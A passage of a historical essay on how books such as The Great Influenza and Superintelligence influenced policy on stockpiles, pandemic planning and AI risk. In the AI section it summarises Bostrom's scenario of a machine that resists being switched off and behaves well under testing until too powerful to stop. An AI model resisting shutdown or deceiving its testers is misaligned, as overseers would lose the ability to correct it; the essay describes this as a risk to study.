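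Congress's auditors complained that the government was spending the money without properly assessing which attacks were likely. Aum Shinrikyo had more than $1 billion and trained scientists, but all its attempts to use germs as weapons had failed. Paul Pillar, a senior CIA counter-terrorism official, thought the focus on exotic weapons drew attention and money away from more probable attacks. The terrorists who bombed two American embassies in Africa in August 1998 used ordinary explosives, and the September 11 hijackers used aeroplanes.

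The warnings may have given terrorists ideas. In April 1999, Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote in a letter that al-Qaeda had noticed chemical and biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", because Americans repeatedly expressed concern about how easy they were to make. A reporter later found the letter on an al-Qaeda computer in Kabul.

Clinton answered the sceptics in *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (The American Presidency Project, 1999). He said the programme was cheap compared with the rest of the defence budget and that it would be irresponsible not to prepare. He said he would be "the happiest man on Earth" if nothing had happened in twenty years and the same critics called him a kook. Public health experts added that better laboratories and disease surveillance would also help in natural outbreaks.

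These are reasonable arguments for some insurance, but they do not show how much to buy, which was the auditors' point. Peters's objection also weakens the novel more than it weakens the case for the stockpile. Anthrax and smallpox were real, the Soviet Union had prepared both as weapons, and a country with no civilian reserve of antibiotics would have been poorly prepared for an anthrax attack.

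### The stockpile in 2001 and 2020

The CDC planned to keep about a quarter of the supplies in packages that could reach a city within 12 hours. Manufacturers would hold the rest and deliver it in 24 to 36 hours. The plan for 2000 included $18 million for antibiotics, $16.3 million for smallpox supplies, and $10 million for equipment, including 5,000 ventilators. The stockpile's first task was to prepare for the millennium bug, in case computer failures interrupted medical supplies.

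The CDC sent a package from the stockpile to New York on 11 September 2001. Within weeks someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people. The stockpile supplied antibiotics for people who might have breathed in the spores, and about 10,000 of them were supposed to take the drugs for 60 days. Clinton's programme was well suited to this attack, which involved no engineered virus. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biological defence laboratory, although outside scientists questioned some of the evidence.

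The anthrax letters also prompted much of the stockpile's later growth. Congress paid for a large expansion, including enough smallpox vaccine for every American, and George W. Bush's pandemic plan later added supplies for influenza. By 2020 the stockpile was receiving about $700 million a year.

Clinton's stockpile was nevertheless far too small for COVID-19. The government had handed out about 85 million respirator masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them. In March 2020 the stockpile held only about 1% of the masks that officials thought the country would need in a severe pandemic year, and the government ordered 500 million more. Even so, the stockpile is still in force, funded and used, which makes it one of the more durable results that anyone has attributed to a catastrophe book.

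### How the story grew

On 28 April 1998 The Guardian published one of the first newspaper reports, a fairly cautious article that Wilson reprinted in *Flashback*. It cited aides who said that books had "deepened" Clinton's interest in germ warfare and that Preston's had alarmed him. It also mentioned Iraq's weapons and the March exercise.

Three days later, in a satire titled *Ted Rall for May 01, 1998* (Rall, 1998), the cartoonist had Clinton decide to develop the whole programme after reading the novel. Serious accounts soon became almost as simple. MIT Technology Review, citing a New York Times story from August, wrote that Clinton's enthusiasm came "largely" from the book. OODA Loop's *TRC Bookstores Recommends* repeated a Washington rumour that the novel had been a catalyst for two of the May directives, PDD-62 and PDD-63. PDD-63 is about protecting computer networks, which have nothing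 to do with Preston's plot.

Clinton himself gave the novel a smaller part in the January 1999 interview. He listed the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the Tokyo and Oklahoma City attacks, the embassy bombings and the old Soviet weapons programmes before he mentioned novels, saying that "sometimes people with an imagination are not wrong". A president has reason to prefer this account to one in which a thriller frightened him into action. The reporters were not neutral either. They and a colleague had already published more than a dozen articles on biological weapons, according to The American Prospect (2001), and Clinton began by thanking them for raising public awareness.

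Later writers mostly kept the simpler story, in which the novel prompted Clinton to act. *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror*, a 2000 critique from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, dates the administration's interest in biological defence from the novel's arrival on Clinton's reading list. After the anthrax letters, the same anecdote made him look far-sighted. In *Germs*, a review of the reporters' book, Crowley observed that people had once snickered at Clinton's "phobia" but now took it more seriously. A terrorism scholar wrote in 2006 that Clinton had called the April meeting "as a result of" reading the novel. In 2020 TIME wrote that the novel had helped guide the thinking that led to the stockpile, though it also repeated Clinton's list of real attacks.

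### Biological War: A Scenario

Annie Jacobsen followed her book on nuclear war with *Biological War: A Scenario* (2026). In it, a Russian scientist tries to destroy dangerous work at the Vector Institute, a virus laboratory in Siberia, and causes an explosion that releases engineered pneumonic plague. Infected travellers carry it to Los Angeles and onto a cruise ship. American officials are slow to recognise the disease and to share what they know, and within days the president is isolated in a bunker.

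Liptak thinks the book is meant to show policymakers the gaps in the country's defences, and hopes it will reach the right people, as Preston's did. So far there is no public record of a head of government reading it or of any government ordering a review because of it.

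## The Great Influenza and George W. Bush's pandemic plan

George W. Bush inherited Clinton's stockpile of medicines and enlarged it as part of a much bigger plan for pandemic influenza. Many people trace that plan to *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic. Barry describes how the virus spread with American troops from an army camp in Kansas, and how officials' mistakes raised the death toll. In one week of October 1918, influenza and pneumonia killed about 4,500 people in Philadelphia.

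The main evidence for the book's influence is still Fran Townsend's recollection that Bush gave it to her and asked for a national strategy. Good Morning America reported her story during the COVID-19 pandemic. It said Bush had started reading an advance copy at his Texas ranch and called her into the Oval Office when he returned to Washington. Townsend was already dealing with terrorism, hurricanes and wildfires, and was reluctant. Bush told her that a pandemic "may not happen on our watch, but the nation needs the plan".

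### Checking the story

The advance copy is puzzling because the book came out in February 2004 and newspapers were reviewing it by March. Bush may have had an early copy of the paperback, which the publisher's page for Barry's *The Great Influenza* (2005) dates to 4 October 2005, but nobody has confirmed this. The New York Times' *The Untold Story of the Birth of Social Distancing* (2020) also calls the book "forthcoming". The mistake does not discredit Townsend, but it obscures that other officials could have read the book well over a year before Bush did.

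Bush read *The Great Influenza*. TIME reported in November 2005 that, according to his staff, he had started it in July and finished it at the ranch. When a reporter asked him about pandemic flu at a news conference on 4 October, without mentioning Barry, Bush recommended Barry's book and said he had read it to get "a better handle" on how decisions would be made (White House, 2005).

Bush named the book within weeks of finishing it, which is excellent evidence that it reached him. But his words suggest he was already worried about flu and read Barry to find out what a president would have to decide. The Los Angeles Times' *President Cites Flu Epidemic Risk, Suggests Role for Troops* reported him as saying the book had heightened his concern, which goes a little further than the transcript.

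The date of the Oval Office conversation is also uncertain. Bush left the ranch on 31 August, two days after Hurricane Katrina struck, so if Townsend remembers the order of events correctly, they probably spoke in September. Yet on 1 November, in *Remarks on the National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response*, Bush said he had told all the relevant departments to act "several months ago". He may have meant only two months, or he may have given the order before he spoke to Townsend. In mid-September he announced an international partnership on flu at the United Nations, and his diplomats had probably been preparing it for more than two weeks.

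Michael Leavitt, the health secretary, knew the book too, and praised its vivid account of 1918 in a speech on 27 October 2005, *Remarks to the National Press Club on Pandemic Preparedness*. He did not say when he had read it, or whether he or Bush had found it first.

Whoever found it, the government was working on pandemic flu before Bush opened the book:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2003 | The health department starts ordering antiviral drugs for a pandemic |
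| February 2004 | Barry publishes *The Great Influenza* |
| August 2004 | The health department publishes a draft pandemic plan |
| April 2005 | Bush signs an order allowing quarantine for pandemic flu |
| July and August 2005 | Bush reads the book |
| 29 August 2005 | Hurricane Katrina strikes the Gulf Coast |
| Late September 2005 | The Senate votes $3.9 billion for pandemic flu |
| Late October 2005 | The Senate adds almost $8 billion to another bill |
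| 1 November 2005 | Bush asks Congress for $7.1 billion |

The April order is especially hard to reconcile with the simple version of the story, because Bush issued it about three months before he started reading Barry. It let officials detain people arriving in the country with a suspected pandemic flu strain, as CIDRAP's *Bush suggests military-enforced quarantines for avian flu* (2005) reported.

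### The $7.1 billion request

Bush announced his strategy at the National Institutes of Health, in a speech that did not mention the book. He wanted to detect outbreaks abroad before they spread, to stockpile drugs and vaccines while finding faster ways to make them, and to prepare every level of government for a pandemic at home. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2005) divides the money like this:

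| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Developing faster vaccine production with cell cultures | $2.8 billion |
| Buying flu vaccine | $1.519 billion |
| Buying antiviral drugs | $1.029 billion |
| Developing new treatments and vaccines | $800 million |
| Preparing federal, state and local government | $644 million |
| Detecting and containing outbreaks abroad | $251 million |

Nearly 87% of the request was for drugs and vaccines. Manufacturers grew most flu vaccine in chicken eggs, which took months and needed huge numbers of eggs. They also could not make a vaccine that exactly matched the pandemic strain until that strain appeared. The administration therefore planned to buy enough vaccine against the existing bird flu for 20 million people, which might give them partial protection. It also wanted factories that could grow virus in tanks of cells, so that the country could make vaccine for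 300 million people within six months of a pandemic starting.

The sum was large for public health spending but small compared with the damage a pandemic might do. That December, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a pandemic like the one in 1918 might reduce American output by about 4.25%, which would have been roughly $550 billion.

Congress provided $3.8 billion in December 2005 and $2.3 billion in June 2006, about 86% of what Bush had asked for. It also passed the legal protection he wanted for vaccine makers, a law that shields companies from most lawsuits over products used in a declared health emergency. Of the June money, $250 million was for state and local capacity, according to CIDRAP's *Congress approves $2.3 billion for pandemic readiness*.

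After the announcement, cabinet members rehearsed a pandemic on 10 December 2005, as Townsend told reporters in the White House's *Press Gaggle After Avian Flu Tabletop Exercise* (2005). In May 2006 the White House published an implementation plan that gave federal departments more than 300 tasks. States, cities and businesses had to make their own plans and "not count on a federal rescue", according to Neergaard's *White House Releases National Pandemic Response Strategy*. The White House's list of documents includes progress reports from December 2006 and July 2007, so officials were still checking the work two years after Bush read the book.

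### Bird flu, Katrina and the Senate

The most obvious alternative explanation for Bush's plan is the H5N1 bird flu virus. It had killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997 and reappeared in late 2003. By late October 2005 it had infected 121 people in Asia, killed 62 of them, and spread to birds in Europe. The virus rarely passed between people, but scientists feared that it could change and begin to spread more easily. The United States was also short of ordinary flu vaccine. In October 2004, weeks before the presidential election, British regulators had stopped production at a Liverpool factory that was supposed to supply about half the American doses.

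In an October 2008 speech, *Pandemic Flu*, Leavitt looked back on the plan and named two events in 2005 that had made it clear the country must prepare: the return of H5N1 and Hurricane Katrina. Walking through medical shelters after the storm, he had thought that a severe pandemic would be far worse, because it would strike every state at once and last more than a year. Leavitt cited Barry on the deaths in Philadelphia, but not as a reason for the plan. Because Leavitt's department was to receive about $6.7 billion of the $7.1 billion, the omission is some evidence against the book's influence on the plan, although he was describing what had persuaded him, not Bush.

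Katrina also gave Bush a political motive for the flu plan. His government had responded badly to the hurricane, and TIME thought the plan suited a president who needed to look decisive again. A Los Angeles Times editorial quoted by The Week reported that critics had detected "a whiff of desperation". But Katrina cannot have led Bush to start reading about influenza, because he started in July, before the hurricane.

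The anthrax letters of 2001 explain less about the timing of Bush's plan. Tom Bossert, who worked in Bush's White House, told Good Morning America that after the letters and the September 11 attacks, officials no longer dismissed unlikely disasters as fantasy. This helps explain why the cabinet went along with Bush, but officials already thought this way in 2003, two years before the plan.

The Senate's votes are the best evidence that Congress would have spent heavily on flu anyway. TIME noted that Bush had requested more than the Senate approved in September, but in late October the Senate approved another $7.975 billion, more than Bush requested a few days later. *Funding Needs for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness* (2006), the transcript of a Senate Appropriations Committee hearing on 2 November, shows that Senator Tom Harkin, a Democrat, was pleased that the president's plan closely resembled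 his own. Harkin explained the resemblance by saying "we're all talking to the same people", meaning government scientists, health officials and drug companies. The main difference was that the senators wanted to give more money to state and local health departments.

The Senate's work was partly tied to Bush's. Senator Arlen Specter, the Republican who chaired the hearing, explained that the senators had moved early because they expected a request from the administration and did not want it to arrive after Congress had gone home. Still, the two groups had produced similar plans by consulting the same experts, and only Bush's was led by someone who had just read Barry on holiday. The senators were also interested in Barry, who testified at the same hearing.

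### How school closures became official advice

The plan's most controversial result cost almost nothing and came from studying whether people could slow a pandemic by keeping apart. The White House wanted to know because a vaccine would take months and antiviral drugs were scarce. In the autumn of 2005 Rajeev Venkayya, Bush's adviser on biological defence, recruited Carter Mecher, an intensive care doctor with hardly any experience of pandemic policy, to study the question. Mecher worked with Richard Hatchett, a cancer specialist who had advised the White House on biological threats, and Lisa Koonin of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

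Their approach relied on the average number of people each patient infects. For influenza, the Institute of Medicine's *Modeling Community Containment for Pandemic Influenza* (2006) put this number at 1.5 to 3 when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks once the number falls below one, so communities would have to prevent more than a third of infections if it started at 1.5, and more than two-thirds if it started at 3.

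No single measure was likely to achieve that, but several together might. Suppose each patient infects 1.9 people, and closing schools, working from home and isolating the sick each prevent a fifth of infections. If these effects are independent, the number falls to 1.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.97, and the outbreak slowly dies out.

Schools seemed the best place to start, since children spend all day close together there. Robert Glass, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, had become interested in the problem through a model of social contacts that his 14-year-old daughter Laura built for a school project. In their simulated town of 10,000 people, half caught the disease if schools stayed open and 500 did if schools closed. The version Glass later published assumed that children and teenagers also stayed at home when schools closed.

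Three other teams simulated a city about the size of Chicago, whose 8.6 million people mixed at home, school, work and elsewhere. The models gave different estimates of how much infection happened in schools, and so of how much closing them would help. The Institute of Medicine committee reviewed this work and described such models as "aids to decision-making", not substitutes for it.

The other evidence came from 1918, the subject of Barry's book. The historian Howard Markel and Martin Cetron of the CDC led a study of 43 American cities, and Mecher's group studied 17. In 2007 both groups reported that cities which acted early, with several measures at once, had fewer deaths. Philadelphia held a huge parade after the virus arrived, while St. Louis quickly closed its schools, churches and theatres and suffered far less. The cities may have differed in other ways, and Barry publicly challenged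 Markel's account of what New York had done.

In February 2007 the CDC issued interim guidance that matched the measures to the severity of the pandemic. Schools would generally stay open if fewer than 0.1% of patients died. They might close for up to four weeks in a moderate pandemic, and for up to twelve weeks if at least 1% of patients died.

### Henderson's objections

D. A. Henderson, who had led the eradication of smallpox and pressed Clinton's government to prepare for biological attack, thought the plan was a mistake. Markel, his former student, called him its "loudest opponent", according to The Washington Times (2020). Henderson set out his case with three colleagues while officials were still drafting the guidance. Inglesby, Nuzzo and colleagues (2006), in *Disease Mitigation Measures in the Control of Pandemic Influenza*, made several objections:

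- Models cannot predict how people will behave. If schools close for weeks, teenagers may gather in shopping centres and fast-food restaurants and spread the virus there.
- Parents would have to stay at home, including nurses and others who keep essential services running.
- The burden would fall hardest on the poor. School lunches fed about 29.5 million children, and many workers would lose their wages.
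- The historical evidence was mixed. In Chicago in 1918, more pupils fell ill during a school holiday than while schools were open.
- Quarantine takes enormous effort. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, Toronto asked about 30,000 people to stay at home because of fewer than 500 cases.

The New York Times was a little unfair to summarise Henderson's alternative as toughing it out until a vaccine arrived. Inglesby and colleagues wanted sick people to stay at home, hospitals to prepare for a surge of patients, and officials to communicate openly. They accepted school closures of 10 to 14 days when many teachers and pupils were ill. Their guiding principle was that communities cope best with an epidemic when normal life is disrupted least.

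Henderson's point about teenagers exposed a weakness in the case for closing schools, because the Glass result depended on children staying at home. His group was also right that few people had weighed the social harms. But uncertainty in the models did not mean that closures would fail, and in a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918, waiting for better evidence could have led to many deaths. The guidance partly addressed the objection by reserving long closures for severe pandemics. Nobody had yet tested whether officials could judge severity in time, or would reopen schools when they were supposed to.

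### What Bush's interest added

The government would probably have bought most of the drugs and vaccines even if Bush had not read *The Great Influenza*. The health department had been ordering antivirals for almost two years, and in September 2005 it signed a $100 million contract for enough H5N1 vaccine to protect about 1.7 million people. It was also about to finish its own pandemic plan. With bird flu spreading and the Senate offering billions, any president would have come under pressure to do more.

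Bush's interest shows more clearly in the breadth of the plan. A health department alone would have had little power to make the transport, defence and agriculture departments prepare for a disease, or to get the cabinet to hold a rehearsal. Bossert remembered Bush as obsessed with the subject. The distancing guidance also began with the White House team, although it drew on research the Pentagon had commissioned to protect troops from bird flu.

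Quarantine was the idea Bush linked most closely to the book. Right after recommending Barry's book at the October news conference, he asked how the government could enforce a quarantine around part of the country, and suggested using the military. Several governors had already objected to a larger role for federal troops in disasters. Congress still made it easier in 2006 for a president to use troops to restore order in a disaster or epidemic, then repealed the change in January 2008 after governors protested. Katrina was at least as important a reason for the 2006 change as influenza.

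Barry's book probably helped turn a concern Bush already had into a demand for a national strategy, and it may also have made that strategy broader. The evidence for this is stronger than for most catastrophe books, but it depends heavily on Townsend's memory of one conversation. There is little reason to credit the book with the whole $7.1 billion.

### From 2009 to COVID-19

By October 2008, according to Leavitt, the government had bought 26 million doses of bird flu vaccine, antivirals for 50 million people and more than 150 million masks and respirators. States had bought antivirals for another 22 million. More than $1 billion had gone to six companies to expand vaccine production. But Leavitt warned that state legislatures were failing to fund public health, and that many states still could not get medicine to people quickly.

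The first test came in 2009, from an H1N1 swine flu that few planners had expected. Leavitt, by then out of office, said in KSL's *Leavitt offers unique perspective on flu vaccine* that the country was ready. The government had antivirals and masks to hand out, but manufacturers still relied on eggs to make vaccine, and most of it arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. The CDC at first advised schools with cases to close for up to two weeks, but withdrew the advice within days when the disease proved milder than the agency had feared.

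Some of the preparations, such as the stock of masks, later ran down. Bossert blamed the loss of momentum on the lack of steady annual budgets, lasting institutions and experienced leaders, all of which can suffer when a new president takes over. The distancing guidance survived because it needed little money. Barack Obama's administration reviewed it for five years before the CDC published an update in 2017.

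When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, Donald Trump's health secretary, Alex Azar, began "marching through the pandemic playbook" that officials had written under Bush and updated under Obama. EconLog, an economics blog that quotes this phrase from Joe Nocera and Bethany McLean's book *The Big Fail*, calls the plan worthless at best. The plan suited the new disease badly because flu antivirals did not work against a coronavirus, children were less central to its spread than the flu models had assumed, and officials had too few tests to know where the virus was.

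Trump played down the danger for weeks, but his administration then used the distancing guidance to encourage states to lock down. According to The New York Times, the shutdown was much bigger than Mecher and his colleagues had thought necessary or practical. Many schools stayed closed longer than the twelve weeks in the 2007 guidance, and some did not fully reopen for more than a year. Many of the harms Henderson's group had predicted followed, including lost wages and missed school meals. Distancing slowed the virus, but researchers still disagree about how much of the effect came from government orders, because many people had started staying home before their states told them to.

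The work on vaccines was more successful than EconLog's verdict suggests. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which took over much of the effort to develop pandemic vaccines. In 2020 it helped pay for several of the COVID-19 vaccines, and the liability law from Bush's plan protected their makers. The first Americans outside clinical trials received a vaccine that December, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was much faster than most experts had expected, but it fell well short of Bush's goal of enough vaccine for every American within six months.

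## Superintelligence, The Precipice and the first government responses to AI risk, 2014–2024

John Barry could show George W. Bush what influenza had done in 1918. The Oxford philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had to persuade readers by argument when they wrote about artificial intelligence (AI), because the disaster they feared had never happened.

### What Bostrom and Ord argue

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a machine that is far better than people at almost every intellectual task, including designing better machines. He argues that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very clever machine could pursue something that people would find pointless or horrible. It would usually have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal. In his best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips turns the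 whole Earth, including its people, into paperclips. Testing might give no warning, since a machine that understood its situation would behave well until it was too powerful to stop. If it could improve itself quickly, people might get only one chance to control it. Bostrom therefore wanted researchers to work out how to control such a machine before anyone built it.

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) covers every danger that could cause human extinction or otherwise permanently destroy humanity's potential. Ord thinks the dangerous period began on 16 July 1945, when American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb, and that people have since gained power faster than wisdom. The Irish Times quotes his comparison of humanity to an adolescent with "an unhealthy appetite for risk". Like Jonathan Schell, he gives great weight to the future generations who would never be born. His estimates, all rounded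 best guesses, put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. AI that does not share human values accounts for more than half of that, at one in 10, followed by engineered pandemics at one in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each.

Bostrom's argument depends on how machines acquire their goals. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that language models such as ChatGPT did not directly fit the scenario he and Bostrom had described. They are not inherently agents pursuing a goal, and their training on so much human writing gives them plenty of information about human values. Ord thought the remaining problem was to make those values guide the models' behavior. He also expected people to build agents out of language models, as companies have since done.

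### From Musk to Obama

*Superintelligence* soon had famous readers. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, a month after it came out, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates recommended it in March 2015. Sam Altman, then a technology investor, wrote that it was the best thing he had seen on the subject.

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new American non-profit, for research on making AI safe. About $1.5 million went to a research centre led by Bostrom. That December Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI, a laboratory that promised to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit.

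Much of the AI risk field was older than *Superintelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California dates from 2000, and Bostrom had founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Musk had told a television interviewer in June 2014, weeks before the book appeared, that he had invested in the London laboratory DeepMind to keep an eye on AI. The book gave people who were already worried a fuller argument and probably made it easier for them to raise money.

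Barack Obama discussed the idea in the autumn of 2016. According to MIT News, he was guest-editing an issue of Wired and chose Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, for a conversation about AI. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reports that some of the questions concerned Bostrom's book. Obama said that general AI, a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, was "still a reasonably long way away". He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. As a precaution, he thought it sensible to look for signs that general AI was coming, perhaps in three or five decades, so that "our kids, or our grandkids" could deal with it.

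There is no sign that Obama had read *Superintelligence*. When he explained why some precaution was prudent, he said he had spoken to "folks like Elon Musk". He had therefore heard the book's argument, at least in outline, partly from Musk, one of its best-known readers.

Obama's officials put the same ranking in writing. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which the National Science and Technology Council published on the same day as the interview, concluded that long-term fears about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund some longer-term research. In a covering letter, two senior advisers wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's general intelligence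 within 20 years.

That reasoning holds only if there is plenty of time. A government that thought a dangerous system might be a few years away would want to know who was training it and what their tests had found. Joe Biden's government demanded that information seven years later.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked for outside views and received 161 responses. Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics, including how to supervise a system when people cannot check everything it does, and how to keep it from resisting interruption. The main association of AI researchers replied that most of its field was sceptical about superintelligent AI "as put forth in Nick Bostrom's recent book". It also wanted safety research, but said that recent successes in narrow tasks had given people a false impression of what AI could do. The sceptics were right about the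 systems of 2016, but they badly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

The White House had held a workshop on the safety and control of AI that June, and Bostrom may deserve some credit for that. But officials also had other reasons to hold one, because AI was becoming a large industry and in March a DeepMind program had beaten one of the world's best Go players. No decision of Obama's is known to have come from the book.

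### Johnson quotes The Precipice

Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, quoted Ord at the United Nations on 22 September 2021 (*PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, 2021). He began by saying that an average mammal species lasts about a million years and that humanity has existed for about 200,000. If those million years were an 80-year human life, he said, humanity would now be 16. He then quoted Ord's remark that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble", which Ord says came from *The Precipice*.

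Johnson was referring to climate change. Britain was about to host a climate conference in Glasgow, and he went on to ask other countries for commitments on coal, cars, money and trees. He cited COVID-19 as an example of gloomy scientists being right. He mentioned AI once, as a way to grow more food.

Johnson's use of *The Precipice* was symbolic. Parliament had passed Britain's target of net zero emissions in 2019, before the book came out, and the Glasgow conference was already Johnson's main diplomatic project. Ord thought AI a hundred times more likely than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe, so his figures would have supported a speech about AI instead. Johnson had raised AI at the United Nations General Assembly in 2019, when he asked whether it would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". Two years later he, or whoever drafted the speech, had a book that took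 the second possibility seriously, but used it to talk about climate change.

### Ord's other route into British policy

On the same day, Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, laid the UK's first AI strategy before Parliament, as her *2021 Statement on the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* records. In the *National AI Strategy*, ministers said they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, and they told the Office for AI, a small government unit, to coordinate work on assessing such risks. A "non-aligned" system has goals that differ from what people want, which is the danger that Bostrom and Ord describe.

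The strategy names neither of them in that passage. But Ord had already advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, according to his biography in *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks that he wrote with Angus Mercer and others in June 2021. In *Paymaster General Speech on National Resilience Strategy delivered on 13 July 2021*, Penny Mordaunt, a Cabinet Office minister, said the government needed to "follow and understand" the work of the Oxford institute where Ord and Bostrom worked. She got the institute's name slightly wrong and mentioned AI first among the dangers it studied.

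A later CSER briefing by Ord, Mercer and a Cambridge researcher, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, cites *The Precipice* and lists Mordaunt's speech and the AI strategy as signs of progress. The three did not claim to have caused either. Ord probably did influence the government's work, but as an adviser, and the book may have mattered mainly because it made him a more obvious person to consult, much as Crispin Tickell's book on climate had done for Tickell. The pandemic had also made ministers more willing to listen to anyone who studied disasters.

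Martin Rees, an astronomer and member of the House of Lords, had helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and had written popular books. He and another person affiliated with the centre sat on a Lords committee that examined how the government assessed risks, and two of the centre's staff gave evidence to it, according to CSER. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a third member recalls joining the committee "encouraged by some of the writing" of Rees, especially his book *On the Future*.

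The compliment may be exaggerated, since Rees was a colleague and members of the Lords are polite to one another. But it is rare direct testimony that a catastrophe book led a legislator to take up a subject. The member had hoped to examine threats from new technologies such as AI, and found that officials seldom looked more than two years ahead. Both the committee and Ord's group criticised the two-year limit, and the government later extended it to five years for accidents and natural hazards.

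### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

None of this work cost much or made headlines until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and millions of people tried it.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking for a pause |
| 13 April | The Financial Times publishes Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" |
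| 24 April | The British government announces £100 million for an AI taskforce |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, meets the heads of three laboratories |
| 30 May | Researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces an international summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | The government names Hogarth as chair of the taskforce |
| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement |
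| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 30 October | Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park |

The March letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, but no major laboratory stopped.

Hogarth, a technology investor, argued in his essay that a few companies were racing to build something they did not understand, with hardly any oversight. He proposed that governments confine the most dangerous research to a highly secure facility. The British government announced its taskforce eleven days later, too soon for the essay to have prompted the £100 million in funding. The essay more plausibly led to his appointment, although he was already well known for an annual report on the state of AI. Bjørn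 Lomborg had got a government job in Denmark in a similar way.

Sunak's meeting on 24 May seems to have mattered more. His guests were Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Afterwards Downing Street said they had discussed dangers ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". As recently as March, the government had proposed to leave AI to existing regulators. Two weeks after the meeting, Sunak announced the summit. His other motives were to make Britain a centre for the AI industry and to give it a visible role in the world after it left the European Union.

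All three of his guests signed the statement of 30 May organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, who had left Google that month so he could speak freely. The Elders, a group of former presidents and prime ministers, soon issued a similar warning.

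The statement reached serving leaders more directly than either book had. Von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole one-sentence statement aloud in her 2023 State of the Union address. She used it partly to urge politicians to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the statement appeared. She also called for an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate science, which was not in the statement. Sunak quoted the statement in October but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk.

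At the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a non-binding declaration. Ord described the meeting as having "an explicit focus on the existential risk from AI", which is a slight overstatement. One session was about losing control of AI, but the declaration refers to "catastrophic" harm, doesn't use the words "existential" or "extinction", and gives as much attention to cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation as to loss of control. Before the summit, more than 100 unions, campaign groups and experts complained that it neglected people whom AI was already harming, for example through biased hiring software, and gave large companies too much influence.

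The AI Safety Institute was the summit's most practical result. It took over Hogarth's taskforce and began testing new models for dangerous abilities, with the companies' voluntary cooperation. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025 and is still testing models, although the prime minister who started the policy has left office.

### Biden's order and Mission: Impossible

Before signing his AI order, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Reed as saying that if Biden had not been worried before, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had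 "helped inspire" the order.

Reed was joking about a president who was already worried, and the dates support that reading. The film opened in July 2023. Biden had dropped in on a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May, and by 21 July, when seven companies promised to test their models, his staff had said they were drafting an executive order. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings, including two cabinet meetings where AI was discussed and two meetings of his science advisers. Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard that software could clone a voice from a three-second recording. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media.

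The order reflected these concerns. It told the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated material, and it covered privacy, civil rights and workers. The part closest to Bostrom's fears used a Korean War law, the Defense Production Act, to make companies report their safety tests to the government. This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, more than any known model had used at the time. A film about a rogue machine might make a president more willing to sign such a rule, but the threshold would not come from the film.

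The order lasted less than fifteen months. Congress had not turned it into law. Donald Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal it, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Did the books work through other people?

Nobody has shown that a head of government changed a decision after reading *Superintelligence* or *The Precipice*. People who think the books mattered usually argue that Bostrom and Ord influenced the researchers and advisers whom leaders listened to in 2023.

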